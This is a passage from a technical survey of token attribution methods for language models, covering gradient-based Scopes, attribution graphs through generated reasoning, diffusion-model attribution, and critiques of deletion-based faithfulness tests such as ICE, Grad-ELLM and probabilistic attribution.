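Semantic Scope is the norm of a logit's gradient, the saliency score of Simonyan and colleagues applied to text. It produced the results in which "liberal" depended most on "Columbia" and "conservative" on "the South". In a prompt that told the model how to behave, "truthful" depended most on "deceive" and "nice" on "argue".

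Liu and colleagues present the first example as a sign of implicit political bias. It is also much like a test of cultural cues, since the name of a university or region hints at someone's politics without stating them. But the score is a norm, so it cannot show whether "Columbia" raises or lowers the logit of "liberal". The pairing of "truthful" with "deceive" has the same ambiguity. A better test for bias would replace "Columbia" with another university and check whether "liberal" becomes less likely.

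### Fisher Scope

Sometimes many next words are acceptable, and explaining any one of them would be arbitrary. Fisher Scope instead looks for the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole distribution most. It measures the alteration by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small change $\delta y$ this is about $\frac{1}{2}\,\delta y^\top F\, \delta y$, where

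$$F = W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) W$$

is the Fisher information matrix and $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities. The direction $u_1$ is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. Finding it requires only $W$ and $p$, so it takes some linear algebra but no further passes through the network.

The pumpkin question shows what this direction means. Suppose "green" and "orange" share all the probability, with $p$ for one and $1-p$ for the other. Then

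$$F = p(1-p)\,(w_{green} - w_{orange})(w_{green} - w_{orange})^\top$$

and $u_1$ points along $w_{green} - w_{orange}$. Fisher Scope then ranks tokens exactly as the gradient norm of the logit difference would. With two plausible answers it amounts to Yin and Neubig's contrastive target, except that the model's own probabilities determine the alternative.

In practice the probability is spread over many tokens, and one direction captures only part of the distribution's sensitivity. Across 1,000 passages, $u_1$ accounted for about 37% of the total on average. Using the top 256 directions requires 256 backward passes, and it improved results on a deletion test only slightly.

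Liu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a translation of Dante's *Inferno*. The word "world" depended mainly on "mondo", its literal equivalent. For a line whose phrasing has no word-for-word English counterpart, the model spread its probability over several ways to begin the translation, and several words of the Italian phrase influenced the prediction.

Fisher Scope discards the eigenvalue for $u_1$, which is the same for every token in a prompt, so the ranking of tokens within that prompt doesn't change. But discarding it makes the scores a poor basis for comparing a cue's strength between prompts. In the two-word example, the eigenvalue contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the two words are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9%. Without this factor, a token can get the same score in both cases, although a small nudge would hardly change the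 probabilities in the second.

### Temperature Scope

Temperature Scope identifies which tokens affect the model's confidence. Any hidden state $y$ is its length $\beta = \lVert y \rVert$ times a direction $\hat{y}$, so the logits are $\beta W\hat{y}$, and a longer $y$ increases all the differences between them proportionally. If "green" leads "orange" by 0.1 in $W\hat{y}$, a length of 10 gives a logit difference of 1 and makes "green" 2.7 times as likely as "orange", while a length of 20 gives a difference of 2 and makes it 7.4 times as likely.

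Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for sequences of numbers, where Llama's predictions form a bell-shaped curve over neighbouring values. When the model continued a chaotic but patterned series, the influential tokens lay in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one, whereas recent values mattered more when it continued a random walk. They also prove that the variance of the curve is $1/(2\beta b)$, where $b$ describes the curvature of the scaled logits around the peak, and conclude that attributing $\beta$ is equivalent to attributing the width of the forecast. The equivalence requires $b$ to stay fixed, but a change to the input can also change the direction of $\hat{y}$ and so alter $b$, which Temperature Scope would not capture.

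Analysts can also choose other directions, such as $v = w_{green} - w_{orange}$, which scores the contrast between the two answers. Replacing the norm with a dot product between the gradient and the token's embedding restores the sign. Together, these two changes give contrastive gradient × input, which is probably more useful for cultural cues than any of the three Scopes as published.

### How the Scopes did in a deletion test

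The deletion test that favoured gradient × input over integrated gradients also included the Scopes. For each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the better of the two older methods, passage by passage. The Scope did clearly better in ten combinations, and one was inconclusive. Integrated gradients did better in the last, translations by the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

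The Scopes have a small advantage because the comparison takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, on the same passages. But Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both older methods in eleven of the twelve cases, usually by 0.05 or less. On English passages with the smallest Llama model, for example, it scored −1.32 (lower is better), compared with −1.28 for gradient × input and −0.26 for random scores.

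Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct token and the test measures that token's log-probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. A simpler reason may be that the methods that did use the correct token differentiated its logit, which ignores competing tokens, while its log-probability depends on them. Nguyen found a correlation of only 0.57 between the prompt rankings produced using a token's logit and those produced using its log-probability. A fairer comparison would include the gradient of the correct token's log-probability.

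The results also depend on what replaces the deleted tokens. The main test used vectors of zeros. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead, a Scope was best or tied for best in all twelve cases, but all five methods scored almost the same, −0.80 or −0.81, on English passages with the smallest Gemma 3 model. With zeros, the scores in that case had ranged from −0.69 for integrated gradients to −1.67 for Fisher Scope. The zeros evidently contributed more to that gap than the methods' ability to find important words did.

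### What "causal" means here

Liu and colleagues call their scores causal attributions. The scores are causal in a definite but narrow sense, because a Jacobian describes how the output would change if someone changed one embedding slightly and left the others alone. An attention weight does not support a claim about the effect of such an intervention. Liu and colleagues list "linearized causality" among their limitations, and they place their methods closer to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients than to experiments that replace a model's internal activations and observe the result.

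As with any gradient, a high score for "Japan" does not predict what would happen if the user wrote "France". It also doesn't identify the layers or attention heads that carry the effect. Each score covers a single next-token prediction, while a reply may contain hundreds of tokens.

### Influence that passes through the reply

Suppose a model answers the pumpkin question by writing "The usual pumpkin there is kabocha", and then "green". An attribution for "green" may assign most of the weight to "kabocha", a Japanese variety of squash, and little to "Japan". *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, by Pan, Liu and colleagues, identifies this as a general problem with models that reason at length, because the intermediate tokens absorb attribution that would otherwise reach the prompt.

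"Japan" can affect the answer through "kabocha" in two ways. First, when the model processes "kabocha", it adds information from "Japan" to its internal state at that position, and the last position later uses that state. An ordinary gradient includes this route because the backward pass runs through the internal states of every position. Second, "Japan" is part of the reason the model wrote "kabocha". With "France" in the prompt, it would probably have written a different sentence. A gradient cannot include this route because the analyst keeps the written words fixed and choosing a token has no useful derivative.

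Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, estimate influence through written words by linking every generated token to all the tokens before it. Their method, CAGE, works in four steps:

1. Apply any attribution method to each generated token, scoring both the prompt and the reply so far.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each token's incoming scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
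4. For each path from a prompt token to the answer, multiply the scores along it. Then add up the paths.

An invented example has three nodes, "Japan", "kabocha" and "green", and treats the rest of the prompt as one block. Suppose the raw scores for "kabocha" are 3 from "Japan" and 2 from the rest of the prompt. For "green" they are 0.5 from "Japan", 1 from the rest of the prompt and 3.5 from "kabocha". Dividing by the sums gives these links:

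| Link to | From "Japan" | From the rest of the prompt | From "kabocha" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kabocha" | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| "green" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The direct influence of "Japan" on "green" is 0.1. Its influence through "kabocha" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so its total influence is 0.52. For the rest of the prompt, the total is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.48. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, uses only the direct scores, without the influence that passes through "kabocha". By that measure, the rest of the prompt is twice as important as "Japan", but with the graph, "Japan" is slightly more important.

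For a long reply, a computer can add up all the paths at once. If the matrix $A$ contains the links, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers paths with two links, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The series ends because no token can influence an earlier one.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for models that reason about pictures. One of its examples, in which the key evidence was an officer's cap, shows how much the paths can matter. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches, following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd.

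### What the graph assumes

The normalisation in step 3 makes the prompt's scores add up to 1 however much the prompt affected the output. If all the raw scores for "green" were a hundred times smaller, because the model would have produced "green" almost regardless of the prompt, "Japan" would still get 0.52. The graph therefore shows shares of influence and cannot measure how strongly a cue shifts an answer.

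Step 2 sets negative scores to zero, so the graph leaves out influences that make a token less likely. Suppose the analyst wants to explain the low probability of "orange". "Japan" led the model to write "kabocha", which made "orange" less likely. The score from "kabocha" to "orange" is therefore negative, and setting it to zero removes the whole path from "Japan" through "kabocha" to "orange". Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can carry useful information, but they drop them because products of signed numbers can flip sign from one link to the next, cancel out or grow without limit.

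The multiplication in step 4 assumes that a token or sentence passes on everything that influenced it, in proportion to the strength of each influence. This is doubtful for whole sentences, which are the units in their experiments. A model might write "Japanese cooks simmer kabocha, which has a green skin", where "Japan" explains the simmering and "pumpkin" explains the skin. If the answer depends only on the skin, the graph still attributes the answer partly to "Japan".

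Readers may also read too much into the words along a path. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that they need not be a faithful explanation when read as text. A strong link from "kabocha" to "green" is evidence that the model used the token "kabocha", but not that it reasoned from the variety to its colour.

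### Testing the graphs

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3. They started from five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a perturbation method that replaces one sentence at a time with end-of-text tokens. The main deletion tests used 500 examples from each of two datasets, MorehopQA and Facts. Questions in MorehopQA require combining several facts from a passage. In Facts, the prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia, the reply lists three of them, and the analyst explains two of those three.

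They deleted whole prompt sentences and summarised the fall in the original output's probability in two ways: RISE, the area under the curve, and MAS, which also measures how well the sizes of the scores match the falls. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter models (five methods, two models, two datasets and two summaries), by 11% on average and 30% at most. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on the smaller models and all 40 on a set of arithmetic problems.

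Adding the graph improved the score in all 40 comparisons, which is good evidence that the links between generated sentences contain useful information. The gains varied a lot, though. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3, RISE fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for perturbation and from 0.395 to 0.361 for integrated gradients, where lower is better. One of the 40 improvements was only from 0.185 to 0.184. On MorehopQA, integrated gradients with the graph did worse than perturbation without it. Perturbation has an advantage in this test because it scores sentences with the same kind of replacement that the test uses.

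Walker and Ewetz ran a different check on the arithmetic problems, where they had inserted irrelevant sentences and so knew which ones should receive no attribution. They counted how many relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 cases, by 40% on average. But an even spread scores best on this measure, even though a model may rely on some relevant sentences more than others.

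Dropping the normalisation made little difference for gradient-based scores. With attention weights multiplied by integrated gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, RISE was 0.351 for the standard graph and 0.354 when the raw scores kept their signs. RISE worsened more for perturbation, from 0.186 to 0.214. Because signs matter so much for cultural cues, a signed graph may be worth trying with gradient scores, although Walker and Ewetz show an example in which it gave misleading results.

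Following influence step by step also helps in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an assistant's message back through earlier turns to the ones that supplied its information. On TauBench, a set of conversations in which an assistant carries out tasks, this raised the share of source turns found from 18% to 87% for two attention-based scoring methods, and from 39.8% to 76.5% for a method that only compares the meaning of texts. Because that last method doesn't use the model's internals, finding the right source is weak evidence that a score reflects the model's own computation.

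A full graph takes a lot of compute because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the reply's length. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduces FlashTrace, which follows importance back through the reasoning in a few steps. It ran more than 130 times faster than existing methods, and even a single step improved faithfulness.

DeltaTrace, the method based on secant slopes, needs no graph between generated tokens and keeps the signs of its scores. Liang and colleagues compared it with FlashTrace on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, using RISE scores, where lower is better. DeltaTrace did better on MorehopQA, scoring 0.070 against 0.128 for FlashTrace, but worse when the model had to retrieve eight separate items at once, scoring 0.429 against 0.352.

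All these deletion tests measure how probable the original reply remains. They don't let the model write new reasoning, as it would if a user changed "Japan" to "France". To include that effect, an analyst has to change the country, have the model generate several new replies and compare their final answers.

### Text that does not appear from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked reply and fills in tokens at any position over a series of steps. A word can depend on words to its right. The answer becomes fixed gradually, so an analyst can ask when a prompt token mattered as well as how much.

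Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapt integrated gradients to this setting. At step $t$, their target score $F_t$ is the log-probability of the tokens that the model has filled in so far. They run the model with the prompt and with the prompt masked, keep the partial reply the same, and record the activations $a$ and $a'$ at one layer. The attribution is

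$$(a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Adding up the entries at each position gives one signed score, and repeating the calculation over many layers and steps shows how the scores develop.

Completeness still holds, but the total includes the scores at positions in the reply. In deeper layers those positions already contain information from the prompt, so some of the prompt's effect appears as attribution to the reply. A score at the position of "Japan" in a late layer may also reflect other words.

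Integrated gradients may be more reliable in diffusion models than in some next-token models. OLMoE, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, the choice of sub-networks can switch suddenly, causing a jump that gradients don't capture. Nguyen measured the completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the true total, and found a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the error fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. In a diffusion model, the error generally shrank as the number of steps increased. OLMoE's attributions still beat random rankings in a deletion test for 91% of the tokens explained, so a ranking can be useful even when the completeness error is large.

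Aswal and Hudelot tried their method on DiffuGPT-M, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters. One task was to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The model was right 91% of the time when the answer was yes and 36% when it was no. They suspected that this gap arose because the model drew on the prompt at different layers for yes and no replies, but the attribution was centred just above layer 7 of 24 for both, which counts against that explanation.

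In a second task, made-up facts formed a chain that led to one of two options. Attribution concentrated on the correct chain about as strongly in the 69 wrong answers as in the 286 right ones. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model located the right facts but made errors in using them. They treat such findings as hypotheses to test by intervening on the model's activations.

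## Deletion tests of faithfulness: Grad-ELLM, ICE and probabilistic attribution

Deletion tests settled several of the comparisons so far, including gradient × input versus integrated gradients and attribution graphs versus direct scores. But running a deletion test requires choosing how many tokens to remove, what to replace them with and how large an effect counts as evidence. Two studies from 2026 found that these choices can change which method looks most faithful. A third replaced deletion with an average over the words that could have appeared in the same position.

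### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, defined the two measures that most such tests use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its original answer when it reads the full prompt $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

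where $x \setminus r$ is the prompt without those tokens. High comprehensiveness means that the answer depended on the chosen tokens. Low sufficiency means that they are nearly enough to produce the answer by themselves.

Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.80 in the pumpkin question, and two methods each choose two tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chosen tokens | "Green" without them | "Green" with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
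|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan", "pumpkin" | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| "Japan", "What" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both methods picked "Japan", so both have fairly high comprehensiveness. Their sufficiency differs more, because "What Japan" alone doesn't indicate that the answer should be the colour of a pumpkin. If a prompt mentions both "Osaka" and "Japan", a method that picks only "Japan" may score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "Osaka" still supports the answer after "Japan" is deleted.

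DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens to avoid relying on one cut-off. They also reported results for random scores as a baseline. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores. Gradients reached 0.059, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text, reached 0.212.

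### Soft versions

These measures ignore the size of the scores. If one method gives "Japan" 0.9 and "pumpkin" 0.5, and another gives the reverse, the test removes the same two tokens for both. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore made the removal random. Their soft sufficiency test keeps each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score. In soft comprehensiveness, the probability is one minus the score. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its embedding in the first test and 10% in the second.

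The scores must lie between 0 and 1, so an analyst has to rescale signed scores first. Rescaling hides the boundary between tokens that support the answer and tokens that oppose it, which is a drawback when measuring cultural cues.

Zhao and Aletras tested the measures by comparing their scores for real and random attributions on BERT-type classifiers. Soft comprehensiveness gave the real attribution the better score 53% of the time, and the hard version did so 39% of the time. The figures for soft and hard sufficiency were 46% and 35%. The soft versions did better, but even 53% is barely above the 50% expected by chance. Ties probably explain some of the results below 50%.

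Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft measures to models that generate text. ReAGent itself is an attribution method, which replaces prompt tokens with plausible alternatives from a second model and records the change. In the adapted test, a token's whole embedding either survives or becomes zero, and the test compares the model's complete next-token distributions instead of one answer's probability. Let $D$ be the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between distributions, from the output for the original prompt. Then

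$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_{\text{blank}} - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_{\text{blank}}}$$

Here "keep" refers to a prompt in which high-scoring tokens tend to survive, "remove" to one in which they tend to disappear, and "blank" to a prompt of zeros. Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

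### Grad-ELLM and the number of words kept

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in these soft measures. Two methods with the same ranking can keep different amounts of text, as in this invented example:

| Token | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| pumpkin | 0.36 | 0.60 |
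| color | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| please | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of tokens kept | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Method B keeps more of the prompt in the sufficiency test, so the output stays closer to the original, and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, so the output changes more. It therefore tends to look more faithful on both tests, even though it ranks the tokens no better.

The effect was large on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, the second-best result among eight methods. The plain gradient kept 21 words and scored 0.087. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method that adds noise to the input, ranks methods by the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so its ranking may have the same bias.

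Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, method A needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which takes the square root of its scores and turns them into 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Method B's scores already average 0.5, so the two methods now have the same scores and get the same results. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the curve by the area under it. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

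They also introduce an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. In each layer, the attention output at the last position is a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each earlier position. Grad-ELLM scores position $i$ by

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_i$ is the value vector, $w$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight derived from attention. The sum over $c$ resembles gradient × input, computed inside an attention layer instead of at the embeddings. For $\lambda_i$, Huang and Chan rescale the similarities that underlie attention to run from 0 to 1, which spreads the scores over more tokens than the usual softmax would. They then combine the scores from several layers and from successive generated tokens. Because of the ReLU, Grad-ELLM can't show that a cue counts against an answer.

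The table gives average results over five datasets, two of film reviews, one of yes/no questions and two of open-ended generation.

| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.460 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
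| Attention | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models, while no method dominated on π-Soft-NS. But its lead on Llama comes from one dataset, the yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. Soft-NC can exceed 1 when a masked prompt changes the output more than a blank one does. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average would be 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of plain attention. On Mistral, it beat random scores by only 0.021. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that worked best on these measures for each model and dataset. They made no such adjustment for the other methods.

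More worryingly, Huang and Chan found that on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, DeepLIFT, gradient × input and integrated gradients all had a lower average π-Soft-NC than random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the wrong tokens highest.

A more conventional test supports the second explanation for Grad-ELLM. When Huang and Chan added tokens back in order of their scores, Grad-ELLM did worse than every method except ReAGent and random scores. They blame its dense scores, in which a little noise can change the order of the tokens.

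### ICE: comparing each explanation with chance

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made the comparison with random tokens the main result of the test:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, and delete or replace the rest.
2. Compute how much of the original prediction survives.
3. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens.
4. Report the win rate, the share of random sets that the real explanation beats.

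Step 2 uses the formula

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone give 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50, so they preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. If they beat 46 of the 50 random pairs, the win rate is 92%.

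Basu and Chakraborty call that strongly faithful, but the evidence from a single sentence is modest, since their formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10. The reliable results are averages over hundreds of texts.

The test removes tokens in two ways. Deletion takes them out, while retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. In the film example, with the same model and explanation as for deletion, infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves only 39% of the signal, with a win rate of 68%.

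Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, including natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. For attention, changing the removal method moved the win rate across that threshold in 5 of 28 cases.

| Model and task | Attention win rate, deletion | Attention win rate, infill |
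|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |

Deletion often gave higher win rates than infill on short texts, but infill gave higher rates for most models on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that a long review with 80% of its words missing is too damaged for the model to use. They recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

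Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons under deletion. The exceptions were inference with Llama 3.1 (97.2% for gradients against 85.2% for attention), news topics with Mistral (60.7% against 51.7%) and long reviews with the small model LFM2 (54.0% against 50.3%). Under infill, gradients did better by a much wider margin on inference with Llama 3.2, winning 83.4% of the time against 42.6% for attention.

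Of the 56 results under deletion, 18 were worse than picking tokens at random. Gradients produced 14 of those 18, which is half of all the gradient results. In the examples that Basu and Chakraborty inspected, the gradient gave its highest scores to function words near the start of the sentence, such as "a", and missed the adjectives. They left out integrated gradients for the larger models because of memory limits, so the finding does not cover every gradient method.

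Their results in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic were just as uneven. Under deletion, attention's win rate in French was 15.8% for GPT-2 and 80.8% for Llama 3.1. Gradients did better than attention for LFM2 in French (73.4% against 59.6%) and for Mistral in Turkish (71.5% against 57.2%), but much worse for Mistral in Arabic (39.9% against 72.6%).

The datasets also differed between languages. When Basu and Chakraborty translated English reviews into French and German, GPT-2's win rate rose from 15.8% to 37.6% in French and fell from 52.4% to 34.1% in German. The results therefore can't be used to rank the languages. But they do mean that if "Japan" scores higher in an English prompt than in a French one, the reason may be that attribution is less reliable in one of them.

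The wording of the instruction also affected win rates. With GPT-2 on short reviews, attention had a win rate of 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one. This 29-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between deletion and infill.

In a separate experiment on sentences of written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared their verdicts with those from raw comprehensiveness. In one case, removing the supposedly important sentences gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the win rate was only 19% because removing random sentences usually had a larger effect. The two approaches disagreed in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of those only raw comprehensiveness gave a positive verdict. A high raw score is easy to misread without random scores for reference, which DeYoung and colleagues had reported.

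### Probabilistic attribution

Infill draws its replacements from other texts, whether or not they fit the sentence. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead weight every possible replacement by how well it fits, according to the model itself. For a prompt $p$ and reply $r$, the score of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(r \mid p_{t \to w})\, B_t(w)}$$

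where $p_{t \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ at position $t$, and $B_t(w)$ is the probability of $w$ in that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't supply $B_t$ directly. Bayes' rule recovers it from probabilities that the model does supply:

$$B_t(w) \propto P(w \mid p_{<t})\; P(p_{>t} \mid p_{<t}, w)$$

The first factor measures how well $w$ follows the earlier text, and the second how well the later text follows $w$.

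An invented example with three possible countries shows the calculation.

| Country in the question | Probability in that position | "Green" | "Orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| America | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| France | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Weighted average | | 0.23 | 0.67 |

"Japan" scores $\log(0.6/0.23)$, or 0.96, for the reply "green" and $\log(0.3/0.67)$, or −0.80, for "orange". The score has a sign and an explicit baseline, but that baseline depends on the model. If the model assigns a high probability to an American setting, the score compares "Japan" mostly with America.

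The average also includes the original token, so the score can understate the influence of redundant cues. After "I live in Osaka,", the model may assign "Japan" a probability close to one. The average is then nearly the same as the original probability, and "Japan" scores close to zero however much the model relies on it. In most models, Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero usually had few plausible replacements.

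The method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but not gradients or activations. Shilpika and colleagues obtained these probabilities by running the models themselves. The method would not work with a chatbot that returns only text.

The probabilistic attribution study scored seven prompts with eight models. On six of those models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters, it compared the method with gradient × input, GradientSHAP, LIME, ReAGent and occlusion, which masks one token or short span at a time. The comparison used comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of random changes to the prompt. In most cases, probabilistic attribution did better than the other methods or came close, though ReAGent would not run on Llama.

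Seven prompts are too few to rank six methods, and the comparison had no random baseline. The deletion curve was also computed by replacing tokens instead of removing them, which gives the probabilistic score an advantage because it measures something close to the effect of replacement.

One of their examples is more persuasive than the averages because the score predicted the effect of a real edit to the prompt. Llama 3.2 gave a confused reply to a prompt that began with the label "Passage". The "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's probabilities favoured "entence", the end of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the reply became more coherent.

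### Deleted text is unnatural text

The main objection to deletion tests is that the model may react to the broken sentence and not to the missing word.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem on Google's small Gemma-2b model. They counted an altered film review as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version, 20 to 81% of reviews were unnatural after deletion, depending on which attribution method chose the tokens, and at least 93% were unnatural after replacement with a mask or "unknown" token. For a version fine-tuned on the same reviews, never more than about 2% were unnatural. The objection is therefore much stronger for general chat models than for the specialised classifiers on which researchers developed these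 tests.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how misleading this can make the results. On a set of articles about clinical trials, an added procedure raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2.

Several replies are possible, and each changes what the test measures. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on texts with missing words, which made such texts far less unusual for the model. But training produces a new model, and Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor wants to know about the one already in use.

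In its original form, soft masking zeroes part of a token's embedding instead of removing the whole token, but the resulting embedding doesn't match any word. Huang and Chan list this as a limitation.

Comparison with random tokens helps because both sides contain damaged text, but it doesn't remove the problem, since the damage may differ. For GPT-2 on short reviews, the attention win rate was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with two kinds of masking.

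To keep the text fluent, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mask the top-scoring tokens and have a second model fill the gaps with words chosen to reverse the prediction. An attribution method is more faithful if fewer tokens have to be masked to reverse the prediction. At most 11% of the edited texts were unnatural for the instruction-tuned model.

On short reviews with the fine-tuned model, one such editor needed to mask about 33% of tokens when using the gradient norm, 41% with gradient × input, 45% with random scores and 46% with integrated gradients. On news topics, all four results were within two percentage points of each other. Integrated gradients used only five steps and a baseline of zeros, so this was not a strong version of the method.

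The gradient norm clearly beat random scores here, whereas in ICE the gradient did worse than random on short reviews for five of seven models. The studies differ in at least two ways that could explain this. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attributed the difference between two answers and used a fine-tuned classifier. They report that attribution was generally less effective on the instruction-tuned version. Their test also has a weakness, because a skilled editor can reverse a review's verdict wherever a sentiment word fits, even if the original word there had little effect on the model's answer.

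A fluent replacement for a cultural cue is often easy to find. For example, "What color is a pumpkin in France?" is as natural as the question about Japan. However, the result then depends on the choice of country, as it does with a real-word baseline.

### What the scores cost

Huang and Chan timed the methods on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per review, gradient × input took 0.63, integrated gradients (16 steps) took 6.45 and ReAGent took 17.5. Part of the gap between the first two may come from software, since both need only one backward pass per generated token.

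Probabilistic attribution takes far more computation. It involves substituting every token in the vocabulary at every position, so a 40-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 produces two million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest keeping only the most likely replacements, but they have not yet tested this.

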